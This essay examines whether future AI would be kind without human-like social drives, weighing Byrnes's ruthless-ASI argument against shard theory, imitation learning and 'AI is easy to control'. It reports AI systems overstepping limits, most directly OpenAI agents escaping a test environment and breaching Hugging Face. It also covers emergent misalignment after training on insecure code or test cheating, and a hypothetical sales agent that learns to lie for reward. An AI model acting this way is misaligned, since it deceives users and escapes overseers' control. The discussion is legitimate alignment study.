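An AI that doesn't care about people need not wish them harm. Byrnes agrees, and illustrates the difference with a retired hospice nurse who is snowed in with her dying daughter. Nobody will ever know what she does. She could torture her daughter out of curiosity, leave her and wash the dishes, or try to comfort her. An indifferent mother would probably wash the dishes rather than torture her daughter. Byrnes expects more than 90 per cent of mothers to comfort their daughters, and he takes this as a sign that people care about others for their own sake.

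That is bad for the daughter, but it would hardly threaten humanity. Indifference becomes dangerous when people are in the way, as in Tallinn's grid world, or when they have something the AI could use. One of Byrnes's readers noted that people have driven many species to extinction, including some they liked, because they wanted the land for other things. The harm an indifferent AI did would therefore depend on its goals and its power. A ruthless chess program is harmless because it can only play chess. An AI that runs companies for years would face many more situations in which people were in its way.

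Another reader thought that ruthless AIs might do a lot of damage but never gain control, because other AIs and people would learn not to deal with them. This depends on others recognising ruthlessness. Byrnes replied that a smart ruthless AI would cooperate whenever it benefited from doing so, and that copies of it might work together if they shared a goal. He also expects every superintelligence to be ruthless by default, which would leave no trustworthy ones to ally against the rest.

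### Desires that are not about outcomes

Step 3 seems to assume that an AI cares only about how the future turns out. But a planner judges its plans by its learned values, and a reader of the essay pointed out that these could attach to any concept the planner has, including obedience, loyalty or keeping promises. Suppose the agent selling cars dislikes telling lies. When it thinks of hiding the rust, it drops the idea and looks for the best honest way to sell the car. An agent that instead wanted there to be fewer lies in the world would care about an outcome, and might tell one lie to prevent ten.

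A search uses any means that the agent's values don't rule out, so the objection is right that search alone doesn't make an agent ruthless. Byrnes can accept this. He thinks there is probably some way to make a powerful planner reliably non-ruthless, and on his account human pride and honesty already work somewhat like this. But he would ask where an AI would get such values if its reward function didn't supply them. The car seller's rewards seem more likely to teach a perceptive agent to dislike getting caught than to dislike lying. Shard theorists are more hopeful that ordinary training would teach it to dislike lying.

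The same reader pointed out that an agent's idea of honesty will have mistakes in it, and that searching through many plans can turn up ones that exploit them. Suppose the agent wrongly judges one dishonest plan in a thousand to be honest. If it considers three dishonest plans, it will probably reject them all. If it considers a million, it will wrongly accept about a thousand, and some of those may be very profitable. But the reader added that any capable planner has to avoid this kind of error, or its plans would fail for ordinary reasons too. The methods that make an AI's plans reliable might therefore help keep its values sound.

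An AI whose values ruled out lying and breaking promises wouldn't be ruthless in Byrnes's sense, since it would respect some norms even when they interfered with its goals. It might still not be kind, because it could demolish a family's house without lying to them or breaking a promise.

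## Do today's language models show that kindness needs no drives?

Today's language models look like a clear counterexample to the idea that kindness needs social drives. They have no hypothalamus and no innate reward for other people's happiness, yet they usually treat people considerately. If a user writes that her dog has died, a typical chatbot offers sympathy and asks about the dog.

An imaginary optimist in Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* objects that people and language models are the only minds anyone has met that can hold a conversation, and hardly any of them are ruthless, so it seems odd to predict that the next ones will be. The objection has become stronger as the models have become more capable. Liron, who shares most of Byrnes's pessimism, began using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in earnest in early 2026. In half an hour it finished work that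 would have taken him a weekend, then stopped and waited for his next request. He had thought a capable agent would be hard to stop because it would go to extremes even to get a cup of coffee. He gave up that idea, though he became only slightly less worried about disaster.

### Borrowed kindness

Byrnes agrees that the models are mostly nice, if sometimes a little weird, and he attributes this to imitative learning. On this account, human drives produced the kindness, and the models learned it from text. He still thinks the models capture a deep and wide understanding of that text. Kindness learned this way can do as much good as any other, but it may not last if a model never produces any of its own.

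Anyone who gives this reply concedes that a machine can behave considerately without social drives. That doesn't refute Byrnes's claim about machines, because the claim covers only brain-like AI. But this limit means the claim matters only if somebody builds such an AI, or if language models come to work more like one.

Byrnes told Liron that Claude's niceness is "not evidence one way or the other" about more powerful AI. That is a little too strong. If his theory predicts both polite chatbots and a ruthless superintelligence, polite chatbots can hardly refute it, but they still count slightly against it if the optimists' account makes them more likely. Suppose today's good behaviour was 80 per cent likely on Byrnes's account and 95 per cent likely on the optimists'. Someone who had thought the two accounts equally probable would now give Byrnes's a probability of 46 per cent.

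Considerate replies also don't prove that a model cares about anyone. They show only how it behaves in ordinary conversation, just as footage of a shop clerk at the till shows only how the clerk behaves on camera.

### The dilemma and the sealed box

Byrnes thinks the kindness that language models learn by imitating people won't last, though it might be enough if it did. He argues that if the models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never get far beyond what people already know, and developers who want superintelligence will eventually turn to another kind of AI that can. Or someone may find a way for language models to get far beyond human knowledge, which he thinks is possible only through open-ended search for whatever works. Either way, the result is an AI built on search, which he expects to be ruthless by default.

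He explains the dilemma with a thought experiment. Millions of language models are sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, with a virtual world to experiment in but no new text from outside. Would they have invented new sciences by the time someone opened the box? People did something like this. The humans of 30,000 BC had no textbooks, but their descendants invented writing, mathematics and industry with much the same brains.

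Byrnes thinks today's models would fail. A model's lasting knowledge is in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and these ordinarily stay the same while the model works. The model can also use the text in its context window, such as the conversation so far and any documents a user has added, so the models in the box could try to keep all their new sciences there. Byrnes doubts this would work, because models already struggle when a context window contains many unfamiliar ideas that depend on each other.

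The alternative is to keep updating the weights with the models' own ideas. As with an AI trained on its own conclusions, Byrnes expects mistakes to build up unless the models keep only what leads to good results. What they learned from people would then gradually matter less. He summed up the problem to Liron as "you can choose alignment or capabilities, but not both". Byrnes expects the models' own material to approach 100 per cent of the total. To use invented numbers, if the original human text counts as 100 units and the models add 10 units of their own discoveries each year, human text makes up half of the total after 10 years, a tenth after 90 and a hundredth after 990.

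The reader who wanted developers to keep training an AI's character as it learned thought it more than 50 per cent likely that the models would stay nice. In the example, if a tenth of the new material were about character, material from people and character lessons together would always make up at least a tenth of the total. The reader also thought that a model could use its existing values to judge what to learn, as people do. A woman who reaches a goal she set herself will often notice if the result conflicts with what she cares about, and this affects what she learns from her success.

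Byrnes answered that people who expect continual learning to be solved somehow tend not to say where the training data would come from. He thinks that once they do, they will find that the data depends on some measure of success, which the models will come to pursue ruthlessly. But he hasn't shown that a tenth is too small a share for character lessons. A small share might be plenty if the lessons rarely conflicted with what brought success, but if they conflicted constantly, the models might learn to follow them only when somebody was checking.

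### How much do the models owe to imitation?

How current models got their abilities determines whether they test the dilemma at all. After pretraining, developers train them further, partly on sample answers, which is still imitation. Byrnes worries more about reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which is a search for what works. The model tries a maths problem or a programming task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to answers that pass an automatic check.

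Byrnes regards reinforcement learning as a thin layer on top of imitation, partly because pretraining supplies far more information. Pretraining on a 1,000-word page corrects the model's predictions at every word, while reinforcement learning on 1,000 words the model writes about a maths problem may provide only one signal, whether the final answer was right. Reinforcement learning may therefore change the model much less, even if developers use as much computing power for it as for pretraining.

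Byrnes also cites three papers from 2025 that play down reinforcement learning, by Yue and colleagues, Karan and Du, and Venhoff and colleagues. As he described such research to Liron, one paper found that when a model gets a right answer on its first try after reinforcement learning, the original model can usually get it within a thousand tries. Other researchers got similar results from the original model by sampling its answers differently, without reinforcement learning. If so, reinforcement learning mostly helps a model find answers it could already produce. Byrnes contrasts this with pretraining, before which a model with random weights might have one chance in 10<sup>100</sup> of producing the same answer.

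A factor of a thousand on short problems could correspond to a much larger one on long tasks. Suppose a model must get every separate step of a task right, and reinforcement learning raises its success rate on each step from 50 to 99 per cent.

| Steps in the task | Chance of success before | Chance of success after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 20 | About 1 in 1,000,000 | 82% |
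| 332 | About 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> | 4% |

The improvement at each step is the same in every row. On the ten-step task, the original model would probably succeed at least once in a thousand tries, much as in the research Byrnes described, but no practical number of tries would be likely to produce a success on the longest task. Mistakes matter less in real tasks, because a model can notice them and go back. Even so, we can't tell from results on short problems how much reinforcement learning contributes to an agent that works for hours.

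There is some evidence that the role of reinforcement learning has grown. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reported in July 2025 that an experimental OpenAI model had scored 35 out of 42 on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, reasoning for hours without any mathematical software. OpenAI said the model drew on recent advances in reinforcement learning and a lot of computing power during the test. One of its researchers said the same reinforcement learning system had helped train a model that wrote code for nearly ten hours in a programming contest. These are the company's own statements, and they don't show how well the models would have done without reinforcement learning.

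Both sides could be partly right. Imitation might supply nearly every step a model can take, while reinforcement learning affects which steps it takes. This would support Byrnes's view of where the abilities come from, but it would make the thinness of the reinforcement learning layer less reassuring. A model trained on a great deal of human writing can produce threats as easily as condolences. Its kindness depends on which it produces, and even a thin layer of training can change that.

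### What the new mathematics shows

The first half of the dilemma, that imitation can't get far beyond human knowledge, faced a new test on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results it considered significant into 372 families. These include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science, and a claimed solution to an algebra problem open since the 1940s. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

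Mathematicians have not yet checked most of these claims. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after somebody found a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. About 42 per cent of the main results had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the logic of a proof. A Lean check doesn't show whether a result is new or important.

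News reports disagree about what OpenAI's independent advisory group thought of the company's math results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* said the group had confirmed the breakthroughs, while International Business Times reported that the group had not endorsed them. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat this as unverified until they can use the model and replicate its results.

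There were doubts about the originality of OpenAI's earlier results. It announced ten in August, and Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI later announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In *Transformation*, a newsletter on mathematics and AI, Kakaes pointed to the long research programme that had made the result possible.

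Even if every October proof is correct, the models haven't yet done what Byrnes's box requires. In the box, they would have to invent a field, master it, and then build another on top of it, without any help. The October problems came from fields that people had built, and the model usually needed only a few hours for each result. Combining published ideas is common in human mathematics too, but it is compatible with Byrnes's view that models work best with concepts from their training data. In his March 2026 essay *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes added that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not produced useful new ways of framing problems. The October manuscripts might contain some, but it will take time to find out.

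The release makes the first half of the dilemma less important in practice. Byrnes admitted to Liron that he would probably have been surprised by what language models can now do, and he has stopped saying that they will plateau. If they can solve hundreds of open problems without passing the sealed-box test, they can be very useful anyway, and developers might have less reason to replace them with a more dangerous kind of AI. Byrnes still expects developers to replace them, because an AI that could found companies and invent new sciences without human help would be worth much more.

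The manuscripts say nothing about the second half, since a proof doesn't reveal how its author treats people.

### Does reinforcement learning make models less kind?

Byrnes thinks that reinforcement learning has already made some language models slightly ruthless. He gave Liron the example of o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and said the laboratories had since worked out how to limit the damage. This fits his theory, because more search made the models more ruthless, but it also fits the optimists' view that developers can notice bad conduct and correct it. The two sides disagree about whether the corrections will keep working as reinforcement learning makes up more of the training.

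Training a model to behave badly on one task can make it behave badly on others, which is called emergent misalignment. When researchers trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, some of the models began to give malicious advice about unrelated subjects. Models that learned to cheat on programming tests have likewise become more deceptive in other situations. But the context made a large difference. Models trained to write insecure code for users who requested it for a computer security class didn't turn malicious in the same way, and telling a model that cheating was acceptable in an exercise greatly reduced the spread of bad behavior.

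These results suggest that a model learns something about what sort of character it is supposed to be, as well as how to do a task. This is roughly what we would expect if its kindness came from imitating people, since people who secretly sabotage a customer's software are often unpleasant in other ways. The results also mean that a small amount of the wrong training can do a lot of damage. Developers can use the same sensitivity to prevent the damage if they know which training is dangerous.

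Agents also acted without authorisation in 2026. OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and breached the systems of the technology firm Hugging Face, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). This is closer to what Byrnes means by ruthlessness than anything in an ordinary chat. Five months earlier, he had told a reader that existing language models seemed basically safe, apart from the usual problems of a new technology. The incident shows that polite conversation is a poor guide to what a model will do when it works alone on a difficult task, though it doesn't prove that borrowed kindness disappears as search increases.

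### Could models imitate the way people learn?

The best reply to the dilemma came from a reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, who thought Byrnes defined imitation too narrowly. Humans invented writing, so a perfect imitator of humans would invent it too. If language models failed in the sealed box where people would have succeeded, this would only show that they were poor imitators. A better imitator might copy the whole process by which people learn and invent, including the social motives that stop most people from being ruthless. It would then go beyond human knowledge and stay about as kind as people are.

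On this reply, invention does need a search for what works, but the search need not be ruthless, since human search usually isn't. If this is right, Byrnes's research on social drives may be unnecessary. Developers would not need to understand the drives, because models would pick up the drives' effects from enough examples of people learning over months and years.

Byrnes replied that models are good at imitating a person at a given moment but not at imitating how a person changes. A model can write like Joe today, or like Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. The diaries of a thousand people who had spent a month on the same subject would teach it the subject and even the usual beginners' mistakes, but not how to make sense of a subject that nobody had yet invented.

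Byrnes gives a more technical reason in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. When a person learns, her brain changes. A model with fixed weights would have to get the same effect using only its context window. Byrnes proposes a test in which developers train a new model on text with all linear algebra removed, then put several linear algebra textbooks into its context window. He predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that the textbooks didn't cover.

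Byrnes's reasoning depends on how the models produce text. To choose each word, a model passes the text through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have worked out. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. Byrnes thinks a model that started with none of these concepts would run out of layers before it got to eigenvectors, and would have to start again for the next word. A student would also find a page about eigenvectors baffling at first, but after a few weeks of study she could read it easily.

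A critic in the comments objected that a model can write notes. The last layer might produce a helpful way to think about matrices, and once the model had written it down, the first layers could use it for the next word. Reinforcement learning could train the model to write notes it could use especially easily. Byrnes answered that notes are just more textbook material, and that no textbook could explain eigenvectors to a complete beginner in a single pass. Another reader agreed with him and expected this sort of learning to be too inefficient to work in practice. The critic still thought it plausible, and added that an AI might automate AI research without learning anything as deep as linear algebra, because people have already developed most of the concepts it would need.

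Developers could also let a model's weights keep changing. One reader mentioned a method from the company Sakana AI that turns a document almost instantly into a change in a model's weights. Byrnes doubted that this was real continual learning. If such a method did work, developers would again face the question of what decides which ideas the model keeps.

The difference between borrowed and innate kindness matters here. Anna's drives produce rewards and penalties throughout her life. If she thinks of a clever business idea that would ruin her friend Ruth, it will feel unpleasant even if no one has ever had that idea before. A language model has no such source of new reactions. It has to work out from past human writing how a kind person would react. This could work for a long time, because the model may understand kind people very well. But the model would then learn from its own answers,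 so a small error about kindness could grow, just as Byrnes expects errors about science to grow.

People share some of this problem, since their moral ideas also drift and their innate drives don't always stop them from becoming cruel. The reader's reply can therefore hold even if the model imitates people imperfectly, as long as its kindness lasts about as well as theirs, but nobody knows whether it would.

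### What finding would decide the matter?

A reader asked Byrnes whether he would change his mind if reinforcement learning came to dominate the training of language models and they still weren't ruthless. He answered that it would depend on what "dominate" meant, and he gave three examples:

- He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained a model by reinforcement learning alone, and got a model that wasn't ruthless.
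- He would probably be confused if a model had so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language, and it still wasn't ruthless.
- He might be confused if reinforcement learning produced results that the original model had almost no chance of reaching, perhaps one in 10<sup>100</sup>, however cleverly anyone sampled its answers.

He added that confusion is a weaker reaction than changing his mind, because he might find an explanation. The first finding would be the most informative, since a model that had never imitated anyone couldn't have copied its kindness from people. That finding would count against his claim about machines as well as his view of language models, unless the developers had included something about people's welfare in the rewards. The third would show only that reinforcement learning was a major source of ability. To count against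 the second half of the dilemma, it would also need evidence that the model was still considerate.

A small version of the sealed box would test both halves together. Researchers could train a model on text that left out a whole field of knowledge, then let it keep learning from its own work with no new human text. At intervals they would measure how much of the missing field it had rediscovered. They would also give it chances to gain by harming someone in situations it had no reason to think were tests.

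| What happens to its knowledge | What happens to its conduct | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| It stalls | It stays considerate | Byrnes is right about the limits of imitation, at least for this method |
| It keeps growing | It becomes more ruthless | Byrnes is right about search |
| It keeps growing | It stays considerate | The dilemma is false, at least on this scale |

Measuring conduct would be the hardest part, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. Researchers would also need to run the experiment with and without continued lessons in good character. If the model stayed considerate only with the lessons, its borrowed kindness would depend on continuing them, but developers would know how to maintain it.

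AI companies may end up running something like this experiment before anyone does it carefully. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes a prediction by Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts a less dramatic change, in which better written memory and longer context windows make models quite good at learning on the job during 2026 and 2027. If written memory is enough, the weights can stay as they are, and the models may keep their borrowed kindness. Developers will find out how much of it lasts if models have to keep rewriting their own weights instead.

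## Could ordinary training produce kindness, as shard theorists hope?

A language model might stay kind only as long as it imitates people. Shard theorists hope for a more durable kindness. They think an AI could develop its own from rewards and experience, much as a child does, without developers first having to work out the circuits behind human compassion.

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, set out shard theory in 2022. The podcast AXRP (2023) described it as a perspective focused on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

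### How a shard forms

Mia, the child who wanted the biscuit tin, pulls a face at her baby brother Ben one morning, and he laughs. The laugh triggers a reward in her brain, which reinforces the thoughts that came just before it, such as going over to Ben and pulling a face, so they become a little more likely the next time he is around. After a few hundred mornings like this, the sight of Ben reliably makes Mia think of ways to please him, and those thoughts affect what she does. Pope and Turner call such a learned influence a shard. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives a similar example, in which a friend's smile triggers the reward and a shard for friendship forms.

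A shard affects decisions mainly in circumstances like those in which it formed. Suppose there is one biscuit left, and Mia's liking for biscuits counts 3 points in favour of eating it. If Ben is watching, her concern for him counts 4 points against, so she gives it to him. If he is asleep upstairs, her concern counts only 1 point and she eats the biscuit.

As Mia gets older, she can picture Ben's disappointment when he wakes up, and picturing it activates the same concern. She may also stay away from the children who tease him because she foresees that joining them would make her care about him less. Shard theorists think people keep their values partly by avoiding experiences that would change them.

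Byrnes could accept nearly all of this, since his account of how Anna came to care about Ruth relies on the same kind of learning. But the example starts with Mia finding Ben's laugh rewarding, and shard theory alone doesn't explain why she does. She might have been born finding babies' laughter rewarding, in which case her concern for him grew out of an innate social drive. Or she might have learned to like his laugh because his good moods predicted things she already liked, such as a quiet house and her parents' attention. If a reward learned this way is enough to make a child kind, Byrnes's claim about people is wrong.

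### What the genome can specify

Pope, Turner and colleagues developed the view in a series of essays, *Shard Theory* (2022). Turner's *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* deals with much the same difficulty as Byrnes's symbol grounding problem. Evolution can't have written "care about your brother" directly into Mia's brain. It could supply only fairly crude rewards and a way of learning from them.

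Optimists argue that if crude rewards were enough to produce human compassion, developers who can offer only crude rewards may not be much worse off than evolution was. Byrnes agrees that evolution faced the same limitation, but concludes that it needed special machinery to get around it.

One defender of shard theory pointed out that blind people presumably miss whatever innate rewards depend on sight, yet they don't seem to care less about others. This is good evidence that people can be kind despite a sizeable change in their rewards. It doesn't show that they can be kind without any social rewards, because blind people still hear voices and feel touch, and Byrnes's theory includes detectors for those too.

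A collaborator of Pope's imagined someone who grew up with the rewards for scuttling spiders and small fluffy animals swapped. The normal and swapped versions of this person would love different creatures but could easily agree to keep spiders in one place and rabbits in another. On this view, human values result from bargains among many fairly simple parts of the mind, so a mistake in one part need not be a disaster. But if the rewards for a friend's happiness and a friend's pain were swapped instead, the two versions would have much less to agree on.

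### How far is an ordinary person from a kind AI?

Pope won the $50,000 first prize in a 2023 essay contest for arguing against comparing AI training with evolution, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. Earlier, he had said that researchers who study how people become nice are like the Wright brothers, who learned to fly by studying birds.

Pope also tried to estimate how much researchers would have to improve on the human process. If one person in a thousand is as nice as an AI ought to be, picking out that person takes about 10 yes-or-no choices, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. One reader thought that perhaps one person in a billion could be trusted never to abuse animals and others weaker than themselves. Even that takes only about 30 choices, since 2<sup>30</sup> is roughly a billion. Pope thought it significant that so little selection makes such a difference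 to how nice the chosen person is.

But the calculation starts from human beings, who already have whatever drives humans have. It suggests that an unusually kind person is not very different from an ordinary one, but it doesn't measure how different either is from a machine without those drives. If anything, it supports Byrnes's research, because it makes the human design look like a good place to start.

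### Does an agent come to want its reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued that reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that lead to it, but doesn't necessarily make an agent want reward. Shard theorists give the example of a simple circuit that rewards a hungry child for tasting sugar. The child learns to like whichever sweets they have tried, such as lollipops or chocolate, without having to want the circuit to fire. Similarly, most adults who know that an electrode could stimulate the brain's reward system directly don't want one, including neuroscientists who could probably arrange it.

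This affects the argument about the agent that sells used cars, which assumed that the agent would want roughly what its reward function rewarded. Before the agent can tell careful customers from careless ones, a lie loses it 6 points on average and an honest sale earns it 2. A shard theorist would expect it to develop a general distaste for lying. Once it can tell the customers apart, it could earn 10 points by lying to a careless one, but its distaste would keep it from trying, so it would never receive that reward. In the same way, most people have never taken heroin, so it has never rewarded them.

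The agent's distaste for lying may not last through many accidental lies. Suppose its estimate for lying to a careless customer starts at minus 6 and, as with the child and the stove, each experience closes half the gap. One accidental lie that earns 10 points raises the estimate to 2, the same as for honesty, and a second raises it to 6. A slower learner would need more accidents, but an AI that sells cars for years will have many. A clever agent could also predict, without trying it, that lying would earn points. Knowing this wouldn't make it want to lie, and if it already valued honesty, it might take care to avoid accidental lies.

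By Turner's argument, therefore, an agent could be honest even if its reward function sometimes rewarded lies. Whether the honesty lasts depends on how the agent explores, how fast it learns and how well it guards against change, and developers would have to get all three right.

### Where the two sides agree

Byrnes and the shard theorists both think people learn their values within a lifetime from innate rewards, and neither wants to rerun evolution. One reviewer of the shard-theory posts agreed with Soares that niceness won't happen by default, and thought that getting an AI to care about others at all, as an end in itself, was one of the hard parts of the problem. But the reviewer denied that kindness was too rare an outcome for developers to aim for.

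The disagreement is about how specific the rewards must be and how closely training must resemble a human life. Byrnes thinks someone has to design the reward function to respond to something like other people's feelings. Shard theorists think a wider range of rewards could work if the AI earned them in the right situations, for instance by helping people. One writer sympathetic to shard theory thought it couldn't fully describe human values without an account of how genes influence them. The twin studies of callousness also suggest the need for such an account, although genes could affect general rewards as well as social ones.

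In a later essay, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes traced much of the wider disagreement between optimists and pessimists to Approval Reward. He thinks that people and today's language models have something like it, and that the two camps disagree about whether powerful future AIs will have it too. This only partly describes his dispute with the shard theorists, since they might expect an AI to become considerate without any such reward.

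### "AI is easy to control"

In 2023 Pope and Nora Belrose published *AI is easy to control*, an essay that put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. They compared training an AI with bringing up a child. Parents can't see inside a child's brain or adjust it, so they rely on role models, rewards and punishments, and most children still turn out reasonably considerate. Developers can read and change every number inside an AI, repeat an experiment as often as they like and reset the AI's memory each time. "When it comes to AIs, we are the innate reward system," they wrote. Pope and Belrose reasoned that if crude methods work fairly well on children, much better methods should work on machines.

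Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, objected that this gives parents too much credit. Pope and Belrose's essay seemed to him to mix two accounts of how children become kind. In one, innate drives make children want to fit in, copy people they admire and treat others well. In the other, parents and society mould them into kind adults. Byrnes leans towards the first. Parents can ruin a child through isolation or malnutrition, but saying that they make children kind sounds to him almost as absurd as saying that they give children four-chambered hearts.

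The comparison with hearts goes too far, because culture has greatly changed whom people are kind to but has never changed how many chambers a heart has. But Pope and Belrose themselves describe the rewards and punishments that parents use as "tailored to their innate, evolved drives". If parents succeed because children have those drives, their success is only weak evidence that training would make a machine without them kind.

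Pope and Belrose also stressed that human drives are simple. Byrnes agreed that they are, compared with a large AI model, and guessed that the drives related to compassion would come to a few hundred lines of pseudocode, a programmer's rough outline of a program. He didn't see how this helped when nobody knew what the lines were. (The combination of a safe is short too.)

Byrnes suspected that Pope and Belrose were relying on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences and supply the reward. He argued that this captures what adults prefer rather than the drives they were born with. The innate drive behind laughter, for example, probably involves hormones and signals in the hypothalamus, and looks nothing like an adult's sense of humour. He allowed that the method might capture adult preferences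 well. That could be enough to make an AI kind, and perhaps better than copying the drives, provided that the AI came to share the preferences and didn't just learn to produce answers that people liked.

Byrnes mainly objected that the essay assumed future AI would resemble language models. Pope and Belrose had argued that if an AI were secretly planning murder, training would tend to take apart the circuits for the plan and use them for something more productive. Byrnes replied that a person can harbour a secret desire for years, through millions of thoughts, without the brain removing it. He also pointed out that a brain-like AGI never stops learning, so even reading a newspaper would make it slightly different from the AI its developers tested.

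Belrose, speaking only for herself, denied that the argument depended on language models. She said developers could include continued learning in their experiments by letting the AI learn for a while in various environments and observing the results. She expected any instability to damage the AI's abilities as well as its alignment, so people would notice. This is a fair answer when the learning is brief and the environments are realistic, but it is less convincing for an AI that will work for years in situations nobody has thought to simulate, particularly if it becomes more capable as its values change.

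Soares made a related complaint in some quick takes on "AI is easy to control". He warned that if people get it wrong, they die and can't retrain the AI and try again. Pope replied that Soares had misunderstood the point about seeing inside an AI. Developers benefit even if they don't understand the AI's internals, because training can adjust those internals directly. Pope thinks this gives much better control than adjusting rewards and punishments from outside. He is right that this is a large advantage over parents, but direct adjustment still needs a target. If the target is a score for visible good behaviour, better adjustment produces an AI that is better at earning the score, which is how the car seller learned to lie to careless customers.

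### Does empathy come free?

Shard theory leaves open where the reward for Ben's laugh comes from. Beren Millidge's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) proposes an answer that needs no social drive. Mia can't experience every situation, so her brain has to estimate how good or bad new ones would be from those she has experienced. She has burned her hand and learned that this is bad. When Ben touches the stove, her idea of his burn resembles her idea of her own, so some of the badness carries over. Millidge argues that a brain could avoid this completely only by storing every concept twice, once for itself and once for others, which would take at least twice the space and experience.

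If Millidge is right, people should empathise most with those who resemble them, which they do, and some empathy should be common among mammals. He cites rats that won't pull a lever for food if doing so gives another rat a painful shock. He also thinks psychopathy may be a broader fault in learning from rewards, because psychopaths often take reckless risks and learn poorly from punishment. An AGI trained on human writing might represent people's experiences in much the same way as its own, and so come to care about them a little. But he acknowledges that it would also be very different from people, spread across a data centre and without a human body.

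In the comments, Byrnes raised a problem with the echo that his own theory has to solve. If Mia's brain predicts a reward when she watches Ben eat chocolate, ordinary learning should remove that prediction, because she gets no chocolate herself. It should likewise remove her distress at his burns.

*Against empathy-by-default* argues that the brain easily distinguishes doing something from watching someone else do it. Anyone who understands the world knows that eating tofu differs from watching a friend, Ahmed, eat it, since only eating it requires chewing and relieves hunger. A resemblance between two cases helps predict whether the second will feel good or bad only if it concerns what made the first feel that way. A man who enjoys the feeling of a fork sliding into tofu can reasonably expect to enjoy sliding it into feta. But if he picked up the tofu only because he likes the taste, the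 resemblance gives him no reason to expect that he will like feta. Likewise, a sociopath who sees Ahmed get punched may be reminded of being punched himself, but he disliked that because it hurt, and watching Ahmed get punched doesn't hurt.

Byrnes grants that a baby who likes hugs may at first feel good when someone else gets one, and that her ideas of being hugged and of someone else being hugged will overlap for the rest of her life. But he thinks the good feeling will fade unless the brain has a special way to protect it. Millidge's point about storage doesn't show that the feeling would last, because a brain can keep a single concept of a burn, valued at minus 10, and learn to add 10 when the burn is happening to someone else, which brings the value to zero.

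Millidge conceded a good deal in the discussion. He agreed that people often lose empathy through experience, and that the effect would "probably wash out" if training pushed strongly against it. He also suggested that the brain passes the signal to another process, which turns it into a reward or a penalty depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. This is close to Byrnes's own theory. Millidge still hoped that the brief effect would give developers a natural starting point for building lasting concern into an AI. They would then need a way to preserve it, which he expected to be most of the work.

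Kaj Sotala's *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023) proposes that people predict one another by running a kind of mental simulation, and that kindness adds one small component, a motivation to value whatever the simulated person would want. An AI that has to deal with people will need the simulation anyway, so ordinary progress would supply most of what it needs to be kind. Unlike Millidge, Sotala calls the motivation innate. Because he thinks something must be added, however small, his view is closer to Byrnes's than his optimistic conclusion suggests.

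Such a component would have one advantage over Sympathy Reward, because it responds to what people want rather than how they feel. But one critic of the preference fulfillment hypothesis pointed out that the same reasoning would make almost any goal easy to install. By that reasoning, a capable AI will also have a clear concept of not killing everyone, and only needs an extra component to make it value that. Nobody knows how to add such a component reliably, which is a large part of why alignment is hard. Another reader thought the component might consist of using the same circuits to think about oneself and others. In that case Sotala's proposal becomes the same as Millidge's, and the brain would learn to distinguish itself from others.

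### Can self-interest turn into care?

Kindness might also begin as self-interest and continue when it no longer serves that interest. One of Byrnes's readers suggested that this could happen without any extra circuit if a child's surroundings were right. Small children can't look after themselves, so they need the people around them to be well and in a good mood. Being nice to those people nearly always benefits the child, who could come to feel good about being nice in general.

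Byrnes thinks this would produce only someone who is charming until the situation changes. To become truly kind, such a child would have to keep the habit in situations where it was no longer rewarded, and he doesn't think people generalise so carelessly. People who wear winter coats in cold places don't keep wearing them in the tropics. Byrnes wasn't allowed to drive as a child, but he didn't conclude that driving was wrong, and he started without hesitation when he was old enough.

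Matthew Barnett, who joined the discussion, thought that people turn some useful rules into moral principles. In a well-run society, theft and violence usually hurt the person who commits them. People learn this, but they come to believe that violence is wrong rather than merely unwise, so they don't start attacking each other when it becomes safe. He took this as a reason to explain people's morality more by their surroundings than by their genes.

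Byrnes answered that it is nearly always sensible to wear shoes that fit and to use a bookmark, yet nobody regards these as moral duties, and people drop them at once when they have a reason to. He argued that something must make people treat certain useful rules as moral, and he thinks it is the innate drive he now calls Approval Reward. Barnett replied that he had never meant that every useful rule becomes a moral one, and that people probably moralise the behaviour they are taught to see in moral terms. He suspected that this tendency evolved because others trust a person who thinks stealing is wrong more than one who thinks it is imprudent. By then both were describing a disposition that evolved for dealing with other people, but it is a disposition to adopt norms, which needn't be kind.

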